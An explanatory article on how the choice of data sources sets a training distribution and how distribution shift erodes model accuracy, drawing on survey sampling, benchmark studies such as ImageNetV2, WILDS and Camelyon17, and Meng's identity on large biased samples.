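# How the Choice of Data Sources Affects Dataset Distribution and the Generalisation of Machine-Learning Models

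## What is a data source, and how does the choice of sources set the training distribution?

Machine learning means fitting a prediction rule, called a model, to examples instead of writing the rule by hand. For example, a team that wants a model to recognise plant diseases collects thousands of leaf photographs, each with a label such as "healthy" or "late blight". A training algorithm then adjusts the model until its answers match most of the labels. A data source is any place or process from which the team draws examples, such as a research station's archive, a website or farmers' phones. Most large datasets combine several sources.

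Sources differ in what they contain. An archive may hold photos of leaves on plain grey paper, while farmers send in photos of leaves half hidden by other leaves. The choice of sources therefore largely determines the training distribution, which is how likely each kind of example is to appear in the training data. The deployment distribution is how likely each kind is to appear when the model is in use. Any difference between the two is a distribution shift, and a model that does well on one distribution may do badly on the other.

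### Target populations and sampling frames

Survey statisticians start from the target population, which Statistics Canada's *Coverage and frames* defines as the set of units about which somebody wants information. A model's target population is all the cases its makers intend it to handle. Survey statisticians can rarely reach a target population directly, so they draw their sample from a sampling frame, which is a list or device such as a register of addresses or a map divided into districts.

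Anyone missing from the sampling frame has no chance of entering the sample. *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) gives the example of researchers who want to study Dutch adolescents and recruit them through high schools. Adolescents who do not attend high school cannot be selected, so the results apply only to those who do.

*Standards and Guidelines for Reporting on Coverage* (Provost, 2003) distinguishes deliberate restrictions from coverage errors. A survey office makes a deliberate restriction when it leaves out remote households because visiting them costs too much, and a coverage error when it misses people because its list is outdated. A team building a plant-disease model can do both, by skipping distant farms to save money and omitting greenhouse crops because nobody thought of them. The model then has no training examples from either group, but the team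 is likely to document only the first omission.

Frames can also contain surplus entries, such as dead people or duplicates. Provost regards these as usually a lesser problem than missing units. If the office can identify the surplus entries, it can drop them and lose only some sample size. Missing units are harder to handle because they may differ from the rest in the quantity under study, and the office can assess the resulting bias only by comparison with an external source. In machine learning, the counterpart of missing units is a coverage gap, which is a part of the target population that no chosen source contains.

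The standard cautionary tale is the poll that the American magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 presidential election. According to *balance* (2023), a paper on software for correcting biased samples, the magazine's sampling frame did not match the population of voters, and its forecast was wrong. The margin of error that pollsters usually publish does not account for this mismatch. It measures sampling error, which shrinks as the sample grows and disappears once the sample includes the whole frame, even though people outside the frame are still missing.

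In *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics*, Puts, Salgado and Daas (2024) apply these terms to machine learning. They call the process that generates the training data the training population, and the cases it has produced the training frame. The training dataset is a sample from that frame. In their account, even a sample that represents the frame accurately can produce a poor model if the process behind the frame differs from the one behind the target population.

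### The mixture formula

Suppose a team uses k sources, and let P₁, P₂ and so on stand for the distribution of examples within each. The training distribution is then a weighted sum:

P_train = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₖPₖ = Σ wᵢPᵢ

Each mixture weight wᵢ is the share of the training data that comes from source i. The weights are non-negative and add up to one. Drawing a training example amounts to picking a source at random according to the weights, then picking an example from that source.

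*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets with realistic distribution shifts, represents the training and test distributions as mixtures of the same domains with different weights. A domain is a group of examples that share a style, subject or setting. In some of the datasets, each domain is also a source, such as one hospital or one automatic wildlife camera. In another, the domains are demographic groups mentioned in online comments, and these groups need not correspond to sources.

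The formula contains three decisions. The first is which sources to include. Leaving a source out gives it a weight of zero, which differs in kind from a small weight. If farm photographs make up 2% of the data, the team can count each one ten times, but this doesn't work if there are none. Koh and colleagues accordingly separate "subpopulation shift", where every test domain also occurs in training but in different proportions, from "domain generalization", where the test domains are absent from training.

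The second decision is how much weight to give each source. Many teams never make it explicitly. They pool all their data, so each source's weight is its share of the total. Duplicates then shift the weights unnoticed, because a web page that a crawl has copied ten times counts ten times. The right weights aren't obvious either. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) distinguishes a sample that contains every group in its true proportion from one with "coverage", which contains every group but not necessarily in proportion. Developers of language models search for the weights that produce the best model.

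The third decision is how to filter examples within each source. Let Qᵢ be the raw distribution of source i, and suppose a filter keeps an example x with probability kᵢ(x). What enters the formula is the filtered distribution:

Pᵢ(x) = kᵢ(x)Qᵢ(x) / Kᵢ

Here Kᵢ is the fraction of the source that the filter keeps. A filter can therefore change both the weights of the sources and the distribution within each one. For example, if a dataset has 50,000 archive photographs and 50,000 farm photographs, a sharpness filter that keeps 90% of the first and 30% of the second leaves 45,000 and 15,000, which changes the weights from 50:50 to 75:25. The remaining farm photographs are also the sharpest ones, so they are no longer typical of what farmers send.

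Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia (2026) made all three decisions in *AgriPath*. They collected 111,307 images of crop leaves from twelve public datasets, three of laboratory photographs and nine of field photographs. They removed duplicates that appeared in both the training and test portions, then cut the collection to 28,482 images, aiming for equal numbers of laboratory and field photographs within each of 65 combinations of crop and disease. For some combinations, the twelve sources held too few field photographs to reach that balance, so the choice of sources had already limited which weights were possible.

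### Why the usual guarantees assume one distribution

Teams normally judge a model by setting aside part of the data before training and measuring the model's accuracy on that held-out part. There is a sound mathematical reason to trust the result if the held-out examples are drawn independently from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on.

Seldin's (2025) textbook, *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, builds its guarantees on results such as Hoeffding's inequality. If a finished model is tested on n examples drawn independently from one distribution, the probability that its measured error rate differs from its true error rate on that distribution by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). With 10,000 test examples, the measured error rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one with 95% confidence.

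A model's accuracy on its own training data needs a further correction, because training selects among many candidate rules and some will fit by luck. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. The more poor archers there are in the trial, the more likely one of them is to win it. The theory can quantify that risk, but not if the competition is held under different conditions from the trial, as when a model is used on data from a different distribution than it was trained on.

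The condition is in the phrase "on that distribution". As a test set grows, its average error approaches the error rate on the distribution it was drawn from. For a test set drawn from the mixture above, that rate is Σ wᵢeᵢ, where eᵢ is the error rate on source i. If the cases in use come from the same sources with weights vᵢ, the error rate in use is Σ vᵢeᵢ. Hoeffding's inequality still holds, but it applies to the first sum, and the user cares about the second. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) starts from this problem. Classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, perform well when training and test data share a distribution, but in practice the plentiful labelled data often come from a different one.

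Arjovsky (2019), in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, illustrates the difference with a translation model trained on United Nations documents. New United Nations documents are in-distribution test data. Requests from ordinary users, which have different vocabulary and looser sentences, are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different distribution than the training data. Arjovsky adds that no method can generalise out of distribution without some assumption about how the new data relate to the old, because the training data are no help if the two are unrelated.

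### Three ways a source can shift the distribution

Dataset shift, the subject of a 2009 collection edited by Quiñonero-Candela and others, is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Researchers classify these shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the input x (here a photograph) and the label y has changed.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the distribution of labels for any given input, P(y|x), stays the same. A team that picks a laboratory archive over farm photographs produces covariate shift, because the backgrounds and lighting differ but a plant pathologist would give any particular photograph the same diagnosis wherever it came from.

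Label shift is a change in how common each label is, P(y), while the distribution of examples within each label, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a model is trained on leaves from a plant clinic, where 80% are diseased because growers send in the ones they are worried about, and is then used to scan whole fields, where 5% are diseased. Suppose also that a certain spot pattern is four times as common on diseased leaves as on healthy ones. In the clinic, a leaf with that pattern is diseased with probability (0.8 × 4) / (0.8 × 4 + 0.2), or 94%. In the field, the probability is (0.05 × 4) / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95), or 17%. A model that has learned the clinic's base rate will therefore flag far too many healthy leaves in the field as diseased.

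Concept shift means that the same input gets a different label because P(y|x) changes for reasons beyond the base rate. One source may label a leaf as diseased only after a laboratory culture confirms it, while volunteers on a hobby website may apply that label to any leaf with brown spots, including those caused by sunburn. A model trained on the website's labels would learn the wrong definition for users who need the laboratory's. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) makes the related recommendation that, where prediction is the goal, errors in the training data should arise in the same way as errors in the deployment data.

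These are idealised cases. A change of source can easily bring all three, since a new clinic has its own cameras, patients or plants, and labelling habits.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a team trains a plant-disease classifier on photographs, 70% from an archive and 30% from farms, and sets aside a test set with the same proportions. Once the classifier is in use, 95% of the photographs come from farms.

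| Source | Share of training and test data | Share in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 70% | 5% | 95% |
| Farms | 30% | 95% | 70% |

Accuracy on the held-out test is 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%. Accuracy in use is 0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 70% = 71.25%. The classifier's accuracy on each kind of photograph is unchanged, so the whole loss of 16.25 points comes from the change in proportions. The loss equals the weight that shifted from archive to farm photographs (0.65) multiplied by the difference in accuracy between them (25 points).

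A larger test set with the same 70:30 split would only make the 87.5% accuracy estimate more precise. The team can use its existing data to find this problem by reporting accuracy separately for each source, estimating each source's share in use, and recomputing the average with those shares.

Published results show a similar pattern. PlantVillage, the most widely used collection, consists almost entirely of laboratory photographs with uniform backgrounds. According to *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis* (2026), image classifiers reach about 99% on PlantVillage, while single models typically reach 60–75% on PlantDoc, a collection of field photographs. *Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (2026) reports a classifier that correctly labelled 771 of 772 held-out PlantVillage images, and calls the figure optimistic. The test images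 were also laboratory photographs, and PlantVillage contains several pictures of the same leaves, so near-copies may appear in both the training and test sets.

Mooraj and colleagues directly measured the effect of mixing laboratory and field photographs. They scored models by macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number per class and averages over the classes, with 100 as a perfect score. ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, scored 91.0 on the combined test after training on both kinds of photograph, with 97.2 on laboratory images and 69.9 on field images. When trained on laboratory images alone, it still scored 96.7 on laboratory images but only 4.3 on field images. Backgrounds and lighting probably do not explain all of that drop. The largest field source for rice covers ten conditions and the laboratory source four, so the network was also tested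 on diseases that were absent from its training data.

### The photographs nobody collected

Suppose the team's helpers visited farms only in the dry season, and the archive has no photographs of wet leaves either. In use, a fifth of all photographs show leaves covered in rain, and the other four fifths arrive in the proportions given above. If a is the classifier's accuracy on wet leaves, its overall accuracy is 0.8 × 71.25% + 0.2 × a. This ranges from 57%, if it misclassifies every wet leaf, to 77%, if it classifies them all correctly.

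The team's data cannot narrow this range. Two classifiers could give identical answers on every archive photograph and every dry-season farm photograph, while one is right 90% of the time on wet leaves and the other 20%. In use, the first would be right 75% of the time and the second 61%. Any test assembled from the two existing sources would give them the same score, because they agree on every photograph in it. This remains true however the team splits or weights the data, and however many photographs it adds from the same sources. A leave-one-source-out test, which trains on all sources but one and tests on the one held back, can show that the classifier copes badly with unfamiliar sources in general, but the held-back source is still one the team already has.

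Splitting one dataset into training and test parts gives both parts the same underlying distribution. Puts and colleagues therefore argue that good test results establish internal validity, meaning that the model has learned the relationships present in that dataset, but not external validity, meaning that it succeeds beyond that dataset. Provost's survey office faces the same limitation, since it needs an external source to assess the bias from units missing from its frame.

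Some gaps in a dataset can be found by counting. Mooraj and colleagues compared field accuracy by disease only for classes with at least eleven field photographs in the test set, which left 20 of the 65 classes. Most of the classes that consist almost wholly of laboratory images could not be evaluated on field photographs at all. The researchers could identify this shortage because every image carries a "lab" or "field" tag taken from its source dataset. The plant-disease team has no tag for rain, so counting its photographs by tag would not reveal that photographs taken in rain are missing.

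## How much accuracy is lost on data from sources left out of training?

The measured losses vary widely. Image classifiers from the 2010s lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points on new photographs from the website that had supplied their test images. Tumour detectors that were 95% accurate at the hospitals that supplied their training slides scored between 50% and 95% at another hospital. The variation comes partly from how much the new source differs from the old ones and partly from how researchers measure the loss.

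The usual method is to train a model on source A, test it on held-out data from A, test it again on data from source B, and subtract. If acc(A→B) stands for the score of a model trained on A and tested on B, the result splits into two parts:

acc(A→A) − acc(A→B) = [acc(A→A) − acc(B→B)] + [acc(B→B) − acc(A→B)]

The first bracket compares two models, each tested on data from its own source, so it mainly measures how much harder B's test is than A's. The second compares two models on the same test and measures the accuracy lost by training on A instead of B. Computing it requires training data from B, which researchers who left B out usually lack. Many studies therefore report only the left-hand side.

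### Six image collections tested against each other

Torralba and Efros (2011) published enough numbers in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* to compute both brackets. They took six photo collections that computer-vision researchers used at the time and trained a separate classifier on each to find photographs containing a car. Each classifier was trained on 500 photographs with a car and 2,000 without. They then tested every classifier on all six collections and scored it by average precision, which is high when a model ranks the photographs with cars above the others. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one would have scored about 5 on these tests.

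The classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own collections and 27.5 on the other five. Each test collection has the same weight in both averages, so differences in difficulty cancel out. The 26-point drop is the average loss from training on a different collection from the one used for testing.

For single pairs of collections, the usual subtraction can be badly misleading:

| Task | Trained on A | Tested on B | acc(A→A) | acc(A→B) | acc(B→B) | Apparent loss | Cost of training on A instead of B |
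|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Caltech-101 | PASCAL | 96.9 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 77.4 | 15.7 |
| Car | MSRC | SUN09 | 68.4 | 9.3 | 28.2 | 59.1 | 18.9 |
| Car | ImageNet | PASCAL | 57.4 | 36.0 | 35.2 | 21.4 | −0.8 |
| Person | ImageNet | MSRC | 20.7 | 61.0 | 78.4 | −40.3 | 17.4 |

The Caltech-101 classifier's accuracy fell sharply on PASCAL mostly because Caltech-101 was an unusually easy collection. In the last row, the ImageNet classifier scored 40 points higher on MSRC than on ImageNet because MSRC's photographs of people were much easier, and a classifier trained on MSRC itself scored 17 points higher than that. The third row shows that leaving a source out doesn't always reduce accuracy, since a classifier trained on ImageNet recognised PASCAL's cars as well as one trained on PASCAL.

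The last column still combines the effects of several causes. Torralba and Efros list four: collections contain different kinds of scenes, photographers frame objects in habitual ways, labellers disagree about what a category includes, and collections differ in their examples of what is *not* a car. They tested the effect of these negative examples by keeping each collection's cars and replacing its other test images with a mix from all six collections. For three of the collections, performance in locating cars fell by about 20%. These detectors had learned to separate cars from the backgrounds in one collection, and they mistook some backgrounds from other collections for cars.

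### Collecting the same test set again

Models can lose some accuracy even on new data from the same source. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the procedure used to create the test set for ImageNet, the photo collection that had been the field's main benchmark for most of a decade. They collected images uploaded in a similar period to the same photo-sharing website, Flickr, and gave paid online workers the original instructions for checking labels. They called the new test set of 10,000 photographs ImageNetV2.

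The best classifier's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the old images to 72.2% on the new ones. The accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The researchers repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of very small images, and found losses of 3 to 15 percentage points.

Chance can't explain losses of this size, because random variation in a test of 10,000 images is about one percentage point either way. Overuse of the old test set doesn't seem to explain them either. Researchers had spent years choosing designs that scored well on those images, which might have inflated the scores. If so, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy, because they had the most tuning behind them. But they generally lost less than older models, and the ranking of the models barely changed.

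Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They measured difficulty by selection frequency, the fraction of workers who pick an image when asked to find, say, all the goldfish. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidates, the classifiers got almost exactly their original scores. But they had matched the selection frequencies of ImageNetV2 to those of the original, so it wasn't clear why the new images should be harder.

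Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found the reason in the matching step. They compare it to matching fair coins with rigged coins that always land heads. If you flip every fair coin ten times and keep those that land heads each time, they have the same record as the rigged coins, but they will still land heads only about half the time on later flips. Selection frequencies from about ten workers are noisy in the same way. A random Flickr image with a high score often got it by chance, whereas an ImageNet image with the same score is more likely to merit it because it had already passed an earlier round of checks.

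Engstrom and colleagues showed every ImageNetV2 image and a sample of the original ImageNet images to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference left 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point (±1.0) accuracy loss unexplained, so about two thirds of the loss came from the new images being harder.

Differences in difficulty can distort newer results too. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports current models' scores on in-distribution and out-of-distribution questions for 24 kinds of visual puzzle. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the in-distribution questions and 80.6% on the out-of-distribution ones, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%. Both were tested "zero-shot", meaning without any training on the puzzles. The in-distribution questions therefore had no special connection to these models' training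 data. GPT-6 Astra's 12-point drop is not evidence that its training lacked a source, because the out-of-distribution questions may simply be harder.

### The straight line and effective robustness

Recht and colleagues also found that a model's score on the old images almost fixes its score on the new ones. On ImageNet, the relation is close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

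A classifier that scores 80% on the old test should score about 68.6% on the new one. Each additional point on the old test comes with slightly more than one additional point on the new test.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, checked whether such lines appear elsewhere. They trained more than 3,000 models, including old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images. They plotted each model's accuracy on its training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. The points often fell almost exactly on a line. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line explained 99.6% of the variation (R² = 0.996). It explained 98.4% for 162 models that identify buildings and land use in satellite images. Changing the design, the settings or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line instead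 of off it.

These lines are straight only because Miller and colleagues replaced each accuracy with its probit. The probit is the point on a normal distribution, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that share of the distribution below it. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2, so the step from 84% to 97.7% counts as much as the step from 50% to 84%. Without a transformation like this, a relation between two percentages has to curve as it approaches 100%.

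The line gives researchers a fairer way to compare models. A new model may do better on shifted data simply because it is better at everything. Effective robustness subtracts that part:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy that the line predicts from the reference test

A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however high its accuracy. A positive value means the model loses less accuracy than others with the same reference score.

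In *IronViT*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent image models on both ImageNet sets under one protocol. PE-Core-L, a model from Meta, scored 83.6% on the original images and 77.9% on ImageNetV2. The 2019 line predicts 1.11 × 83.6 − 20.2, or about 72.6%, so its effective robustness is about 5 points. The same calculation gives 4 to 5 points for the other four models. All five still score 5.7 to 6.7 points lower on the new images, about half the loss that Recht and colleagues measured.

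The two groups of models in this comparison were trained differently. The 2019 line describes classifiers trained on ImageNet's own training photographs, so the original test was in-distribution for them. The five newer models were trained on far broader collections and were tested on both sets zero-shot, so some of their advantage may come from never having specialised in ImageNet.

### Objects in unusual places and cameras in new ones

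Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to avoid the biases common in web photographs. They paid people to photograph household objects in their own homes, with instructions about the room, the angle and the object's position, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. Classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

The accuracy gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet, a test set of household photographs, has mostly closed. *Perception Encoder* (2025) introduced a family of image-text models. The largest scores 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on ImageNetV2 and 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet categories that also occur in ImageNet. A test with 113 categories has fewer possible wrong answers than one with ImageNet's thousand, so the higher ObjectNet score doesn't mean that its photographs are easier. On all 313 ObjectNet categories, the model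 scores 79.0%.

The WILDS benchmark includes a dataset of photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with test photographs taken by cameras that supplied no training data. In the baseline runs of Koh and colleagues, the macro-F1 score fell from 47 on cameras used in training to 31 on new ones. Each camera has a fixed background, angle and lighting, so a model can learn what an animal looks like only in that setting.

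Miller and colleagues also found a linear relationship between models' accuracy at familiar cameras and at new ones, but it was weaker. It explained 88% of the variation among models pretrained on ImageNet and only 54% among those trained only on the wildlife photographs. The two groups also followed different lines. A model's earlier training data can therefore change its accuracy at a new camera, even if its accuracy at familiar cameras stays the same.

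### Hospitals and laboratories

In medicine, testing a model on data from an outside institution is called external validation. In *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis*, Yu, Mohajer and Eng (2022) reviewed 86 algorithms that had been tested this way. About 81% performed worse on the outside data. Roughly half lost at least 0.05 on a performance scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter lost at least 0.10. The typical loss was therefore modest, but a buyer could not assume that a particular algorithm would lose so little.

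*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis warning system at the University of Michigan's hospital. Epic, a large supplier of medical-records software, had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so chance gives 0.5.

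Part of the difference may come from concept shift rather than new patients, because the two evaluations defined sepsis differently. The same can happen in any task where labels depend on judgement. In *Faces of Fairness*, Hosseini, Pourramezan Fard and Mahoor (2025) train facial-expression models on three photo collections and test them on a fourth. They name cultural and subjective differences in labelling as one way such collections come to differ.

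One way to separate the causes is to have the same experts relabel a sample from both institutions. If the accuracy loss shrinks, the labels caused part of it. If it doesn't, the remaining possible causes are the patients, the equipment and the difficulty of the cases.

Camelyon17, a WILDS dataset of tissue images from breast-cancer patients, tests whether a model can tell if a small patch of tissue contains a tumour. Koh and colleagues' baseline models were 93% accurate on images from the training hospitals and 70% accurate on images from a new one. Disagreement over labels is a less likely explanation here, since Miller and colleagues attribute the shift largely to how hospitals stain and scan their slides.

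The straight-line relationship also fails here. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had accuracies at the new hospital ranging from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95%. A hospital could not tell from scores elsewhere which of these models would work well on its own images. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the spread. Training on artificially altered images (data augmentation) reduced it considerably, but some remained.

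### When better scores at home mean worse scores elsewhere

For some models on Camelyon17, accuracy at the new hospital falls as accuracy at the training hospitals rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started with ten networks of the same design, each trained from a different random starting point. They froze everything except the last layer and retrained that layer many times, for between one and ten passes through the data, which produced 1,000 models. Within nearly every group that shared a starting network, the models with slightly higher accuracy at the training hospitals had lower accuracy at the new hospital.

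The differences at the training hospitals were small, so the team also used a method that pushes models to rely on different features of the images. The resulting 24,000 models covered a much wider range. In some groups, accuracy at the new hospital rose with accuracy at the training hospitals up to a point, then fell. Presumably the models were getting better at recognising tumours up to that point, and beyond it were fitting details that helped only at the training hospitals.

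Teney and colleagues explain the reversal with a simple model. Suppose we want to predict a quantity y. Some features of the input have the same relation to y everywhere. Others are spurious, meaning that their link with y depends on the source. They write a spurious feature as

s = y + α × noise

where α differs between sources. If α is small in the training data, s is nearly a copy of y, and a model that uses it will have a lower error there. At a source with a large α, the same feature is mostly noise, and the model still trusts it.

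For example, suppose y and the noise each have a variance of 1, and α² is 0.1 in training and 4 at the new source. The best linear prediction from s alone in training is 0.91 × s, with a mean squared error of 0.09. At the new source, the same rule has an error of about 3.3, while always predicting the average would give an error of 1.

Earlier studies had missed this pattern, and Teney and colleagues think the reason is that they compared too narrow a range of models. To show this, they plotted only the models that had trained for ten passes and put all the starting networks on one chart. The backward slope disappeared, leaving a vertical band of models with similar accuracy at the training hospitals and very different accuracy at the new one. They list five patterns that such a chart can show:

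- a rising line, when the shift is mild
- a vertical line, when the training data don't determine which features the model uses
- a flat line at low accuracy, when the shift is so severe that nothing transfers
- no clear trend, when models vary widely on both tests
- a falling line, when the features that help on the training sources do harm elsewhere

A team can't tell in advance which of these applies to its problem. To find out, it needs labelled data from the new source and a varied set of models, and with those it could simply pick the model that does best on the new data.

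### Failing subgroups behind a good average

A strong positive correlation between models' accuracy on familiar and new data sources can hide a negative one. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models on four chest X-ray datasets to decide whether an image shows anything abnormal, then tested them on a fifth dataset of 71,433 images. Across the models, accuracy on the original four sources and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of +0.86, where +1 would be a perfect straight-line increase.

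They then looked for images on which this relation fails, using a method called OODSelect. It records which models classify which images correctly and searches for a subset of a given size where the correlation is as low as possible. It found a subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the new dataset, on which the correlation was −0.60, so models that did better on the old data tended to do worse on these images.

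A search like this will always find something because it selects for the result it reports, so the researchers calculated the final correlations with models not used in the search. Randomly chosen subsets kept a strong positive correlation. The researchers also checked whether OODSelect was just selecting difficult images. The images that the most models got wrong gave a correlation near zero, so difficulty or bad labels alone would not produce the negative correlation.

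The size of the problem varied greatly across datasets. The table shows the largest subset of each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Task | New source or group | Images or comments in the full test | Largest subset with a falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 |
| Tumour detection | Hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 |
| Toxic comments | Other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 |
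| Wildlife photographs | Another camera location | 6,122 | 1,500 |
| Objects in different art styles | Sketches | 3,929 | 250 |

The X-ray subset partly reflected medical conditions. Models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs, and on patients with an enlarged central chest area. In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". She is describing the extreme case, since a correlation of −0.60 is a tendency across many models and doesn't mean that the top model comes last on every such subset.

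*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and argues that the straight line is an artefact of the benchmarks, because their test sets rarely contain changes that make a helpful spurious feature harmful. If wildlife photographs from two places both show camels on sand, a model that relies on the sand will do well on both, and researchers will see a reassuring line. The line would break only if the test set included photographs of camels on grass.

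I find this explanation compatible with the experiments on Camelyon17, where staining differs between hospitals and the line does fail. 

It also limits what a team can infer about its own deployment from a rising line, since the line covers only the kinds of change that the test set contains.

### Places, languages and species

The same gaps appear on a larger scale when whole countries are missing. *No Classification without Representation* (Shankar, Halpern and colleagues, 2017) traced the origins of photographs in two popular collections. About 45% of the ImageNet photographs whose country could be identified came from the United States, and about 3% came from China and India together. Classifiers trained on such collections were less confident in recognising a bridegroom in photographs from Ethiopia or Pakistan than in those from the United States.

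De Vries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, measured the loss of accuracy with Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world, labelled with each family's income. They tested six object-recognition systems, most of them commercial. Accuracy was about 10 points lower for the poorest homes than for the richest, and 15 to 20 points lower for Somalia and Burkina Faso than for the United States. Some items look different from place to place, such as soap, which may be a bar or come in a pump bottle, while others look the same but appear in unfamiliar rooms.

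Dollar Street is still hard for recent models. The largest model in *Perception Encoder* scores 62.3% on Dollar Street's 58 categories and 85.4% on ImageNet. The 23-point difference does not measure geographic loss, because the two tests have different categories and labels. A breakdown by country or income would be more informative, since it would compare homes within one test. ImageNet accuracy is also a poor guide to small differences on Dollar Street. The smallest model in the family scores 0.2 points higher than SigLIP2-B, a model of the same size, on ImageNet, but 3.8 points lower on Dollar Street.

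There is a similar regional gap in accuracy on satellite images. The satellite dataset in WILDS has training images from 2002 to 2013 and test images from 2016 to 2018. The baseline model of Koh and colleagues was right on 53% of images overall but only 32% in its worst region. The images differ by both year and region, so overall accuracy alone would not have shown a team where the model fails or why.

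Text collections cover some languages much more than others. About 93% of the words in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were English. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives a later model's scores on a multiple-choice exam in many languages. GPT-4 scored 85.5% in English and 62.0% in Telugu, which has more than 80 million native speakers. OpenAI machine-translated the questions into Telugu, so translation errors may account for part of the difference. A fairer test would have Telugu speakers write or check the questions.

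In biology, the sources left out of training are species. A protein language model learns from the amino-acid sequences of known proteins and estimates how likely a sequence is. Biologists use these estimates to judge whether a change to a protein is likely to work. *Protein Language Models Are Biased by Unequal Sequence Sampling across the Tree of Life* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024) compared the estimates for versions of the same protein from different species. Some species consistently received higher estimates across proteins, which the researchers traced to how well each species and its relatives are represented in the sequence databases.

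The bias matters most when biologists use the model to design proteins. A search for sequences that the model rates as more likely tends to drift towards those typical of the favoured species. If the starting protein comes from a hot-spring microbe, the search can remove the changes that let it survive heat, even as the model's score for the protein rises.

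## Why does a larger sample from the same sources not repair a poor choice of sources?

A larger sample reduces random error, but not the systematic error caused by a poor choice of sources. If 70% of a team's leaf photographs come from an archive, a million more collected in the same way will also be 70% archive photographs. For simple averages, there is an exact formula for how little the extra data help. The problem is less severe for trained models, because a model can sometimes learn the right rule from a skewed sample.

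### Meng's identity

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares the average of some quantity in a dataset with its average in the whole population. The quantity could be age, or it could be 1 for people who support a candidate and 0 for everyone else. The error of the sample average is always

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The last factor, σ, is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population. If everyone has the same value, σ is zero and a single record gives the right average.

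The middle factor depends on f, the fraction of the population in the dataset. It is zero if the dataset includes everyone and about 10 if it includes 1% of the population.

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the population between the quantity and whether a person is recorded (1 for people in the dataset, 0 for the rest). It is positive if people with high values are more likely to be recorded. In a simple random sample, where everyone is equally likely to be selected, ρ differs from zero only by chance.

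The error equals the covariance between being recorded and the quantity, divided by f. That covariance is ρ × √(f(1 − f)) × σ, and dividing it by f gives the formula. It holds for any method of data collection, provided the recorded values are correct.

Meng uses the identity to calculate an effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error. A random sample of m people has an expected squared error of about σ²/m. Setting this equal to the square of the error above gives

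m ≈ f/(1 − f) × 1/ρ²

Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election. About 231.6 million people were eligible to vote, and Meng guesses that the polls in the final weeks together reached up to 1% of them, or 2.3 million people. Using data from a large election survey, Meng estimates a ρ of about −0.005 for reporting support for Donald Trump. The effective sample size is then 0.01/0.99 × 1/0.005², or about 400.

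A correlation of 0.005 is large for a population of this size, because a simple random sample would typically have a correlation of about 1/√N, or 0.00007. A correlation of this size would arise, for example, if exactly half of all voters supported a candidate and the polls reached 0.95% of supporters and 1.05% of everyone else. The polls would then put support at 47.5%, which is 2.5 points too low. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million responses is less than 0.1 points, so the pollsters would be almost certain of a wrong answer. Meng warns that this false confidence grows with the size of the dataset.

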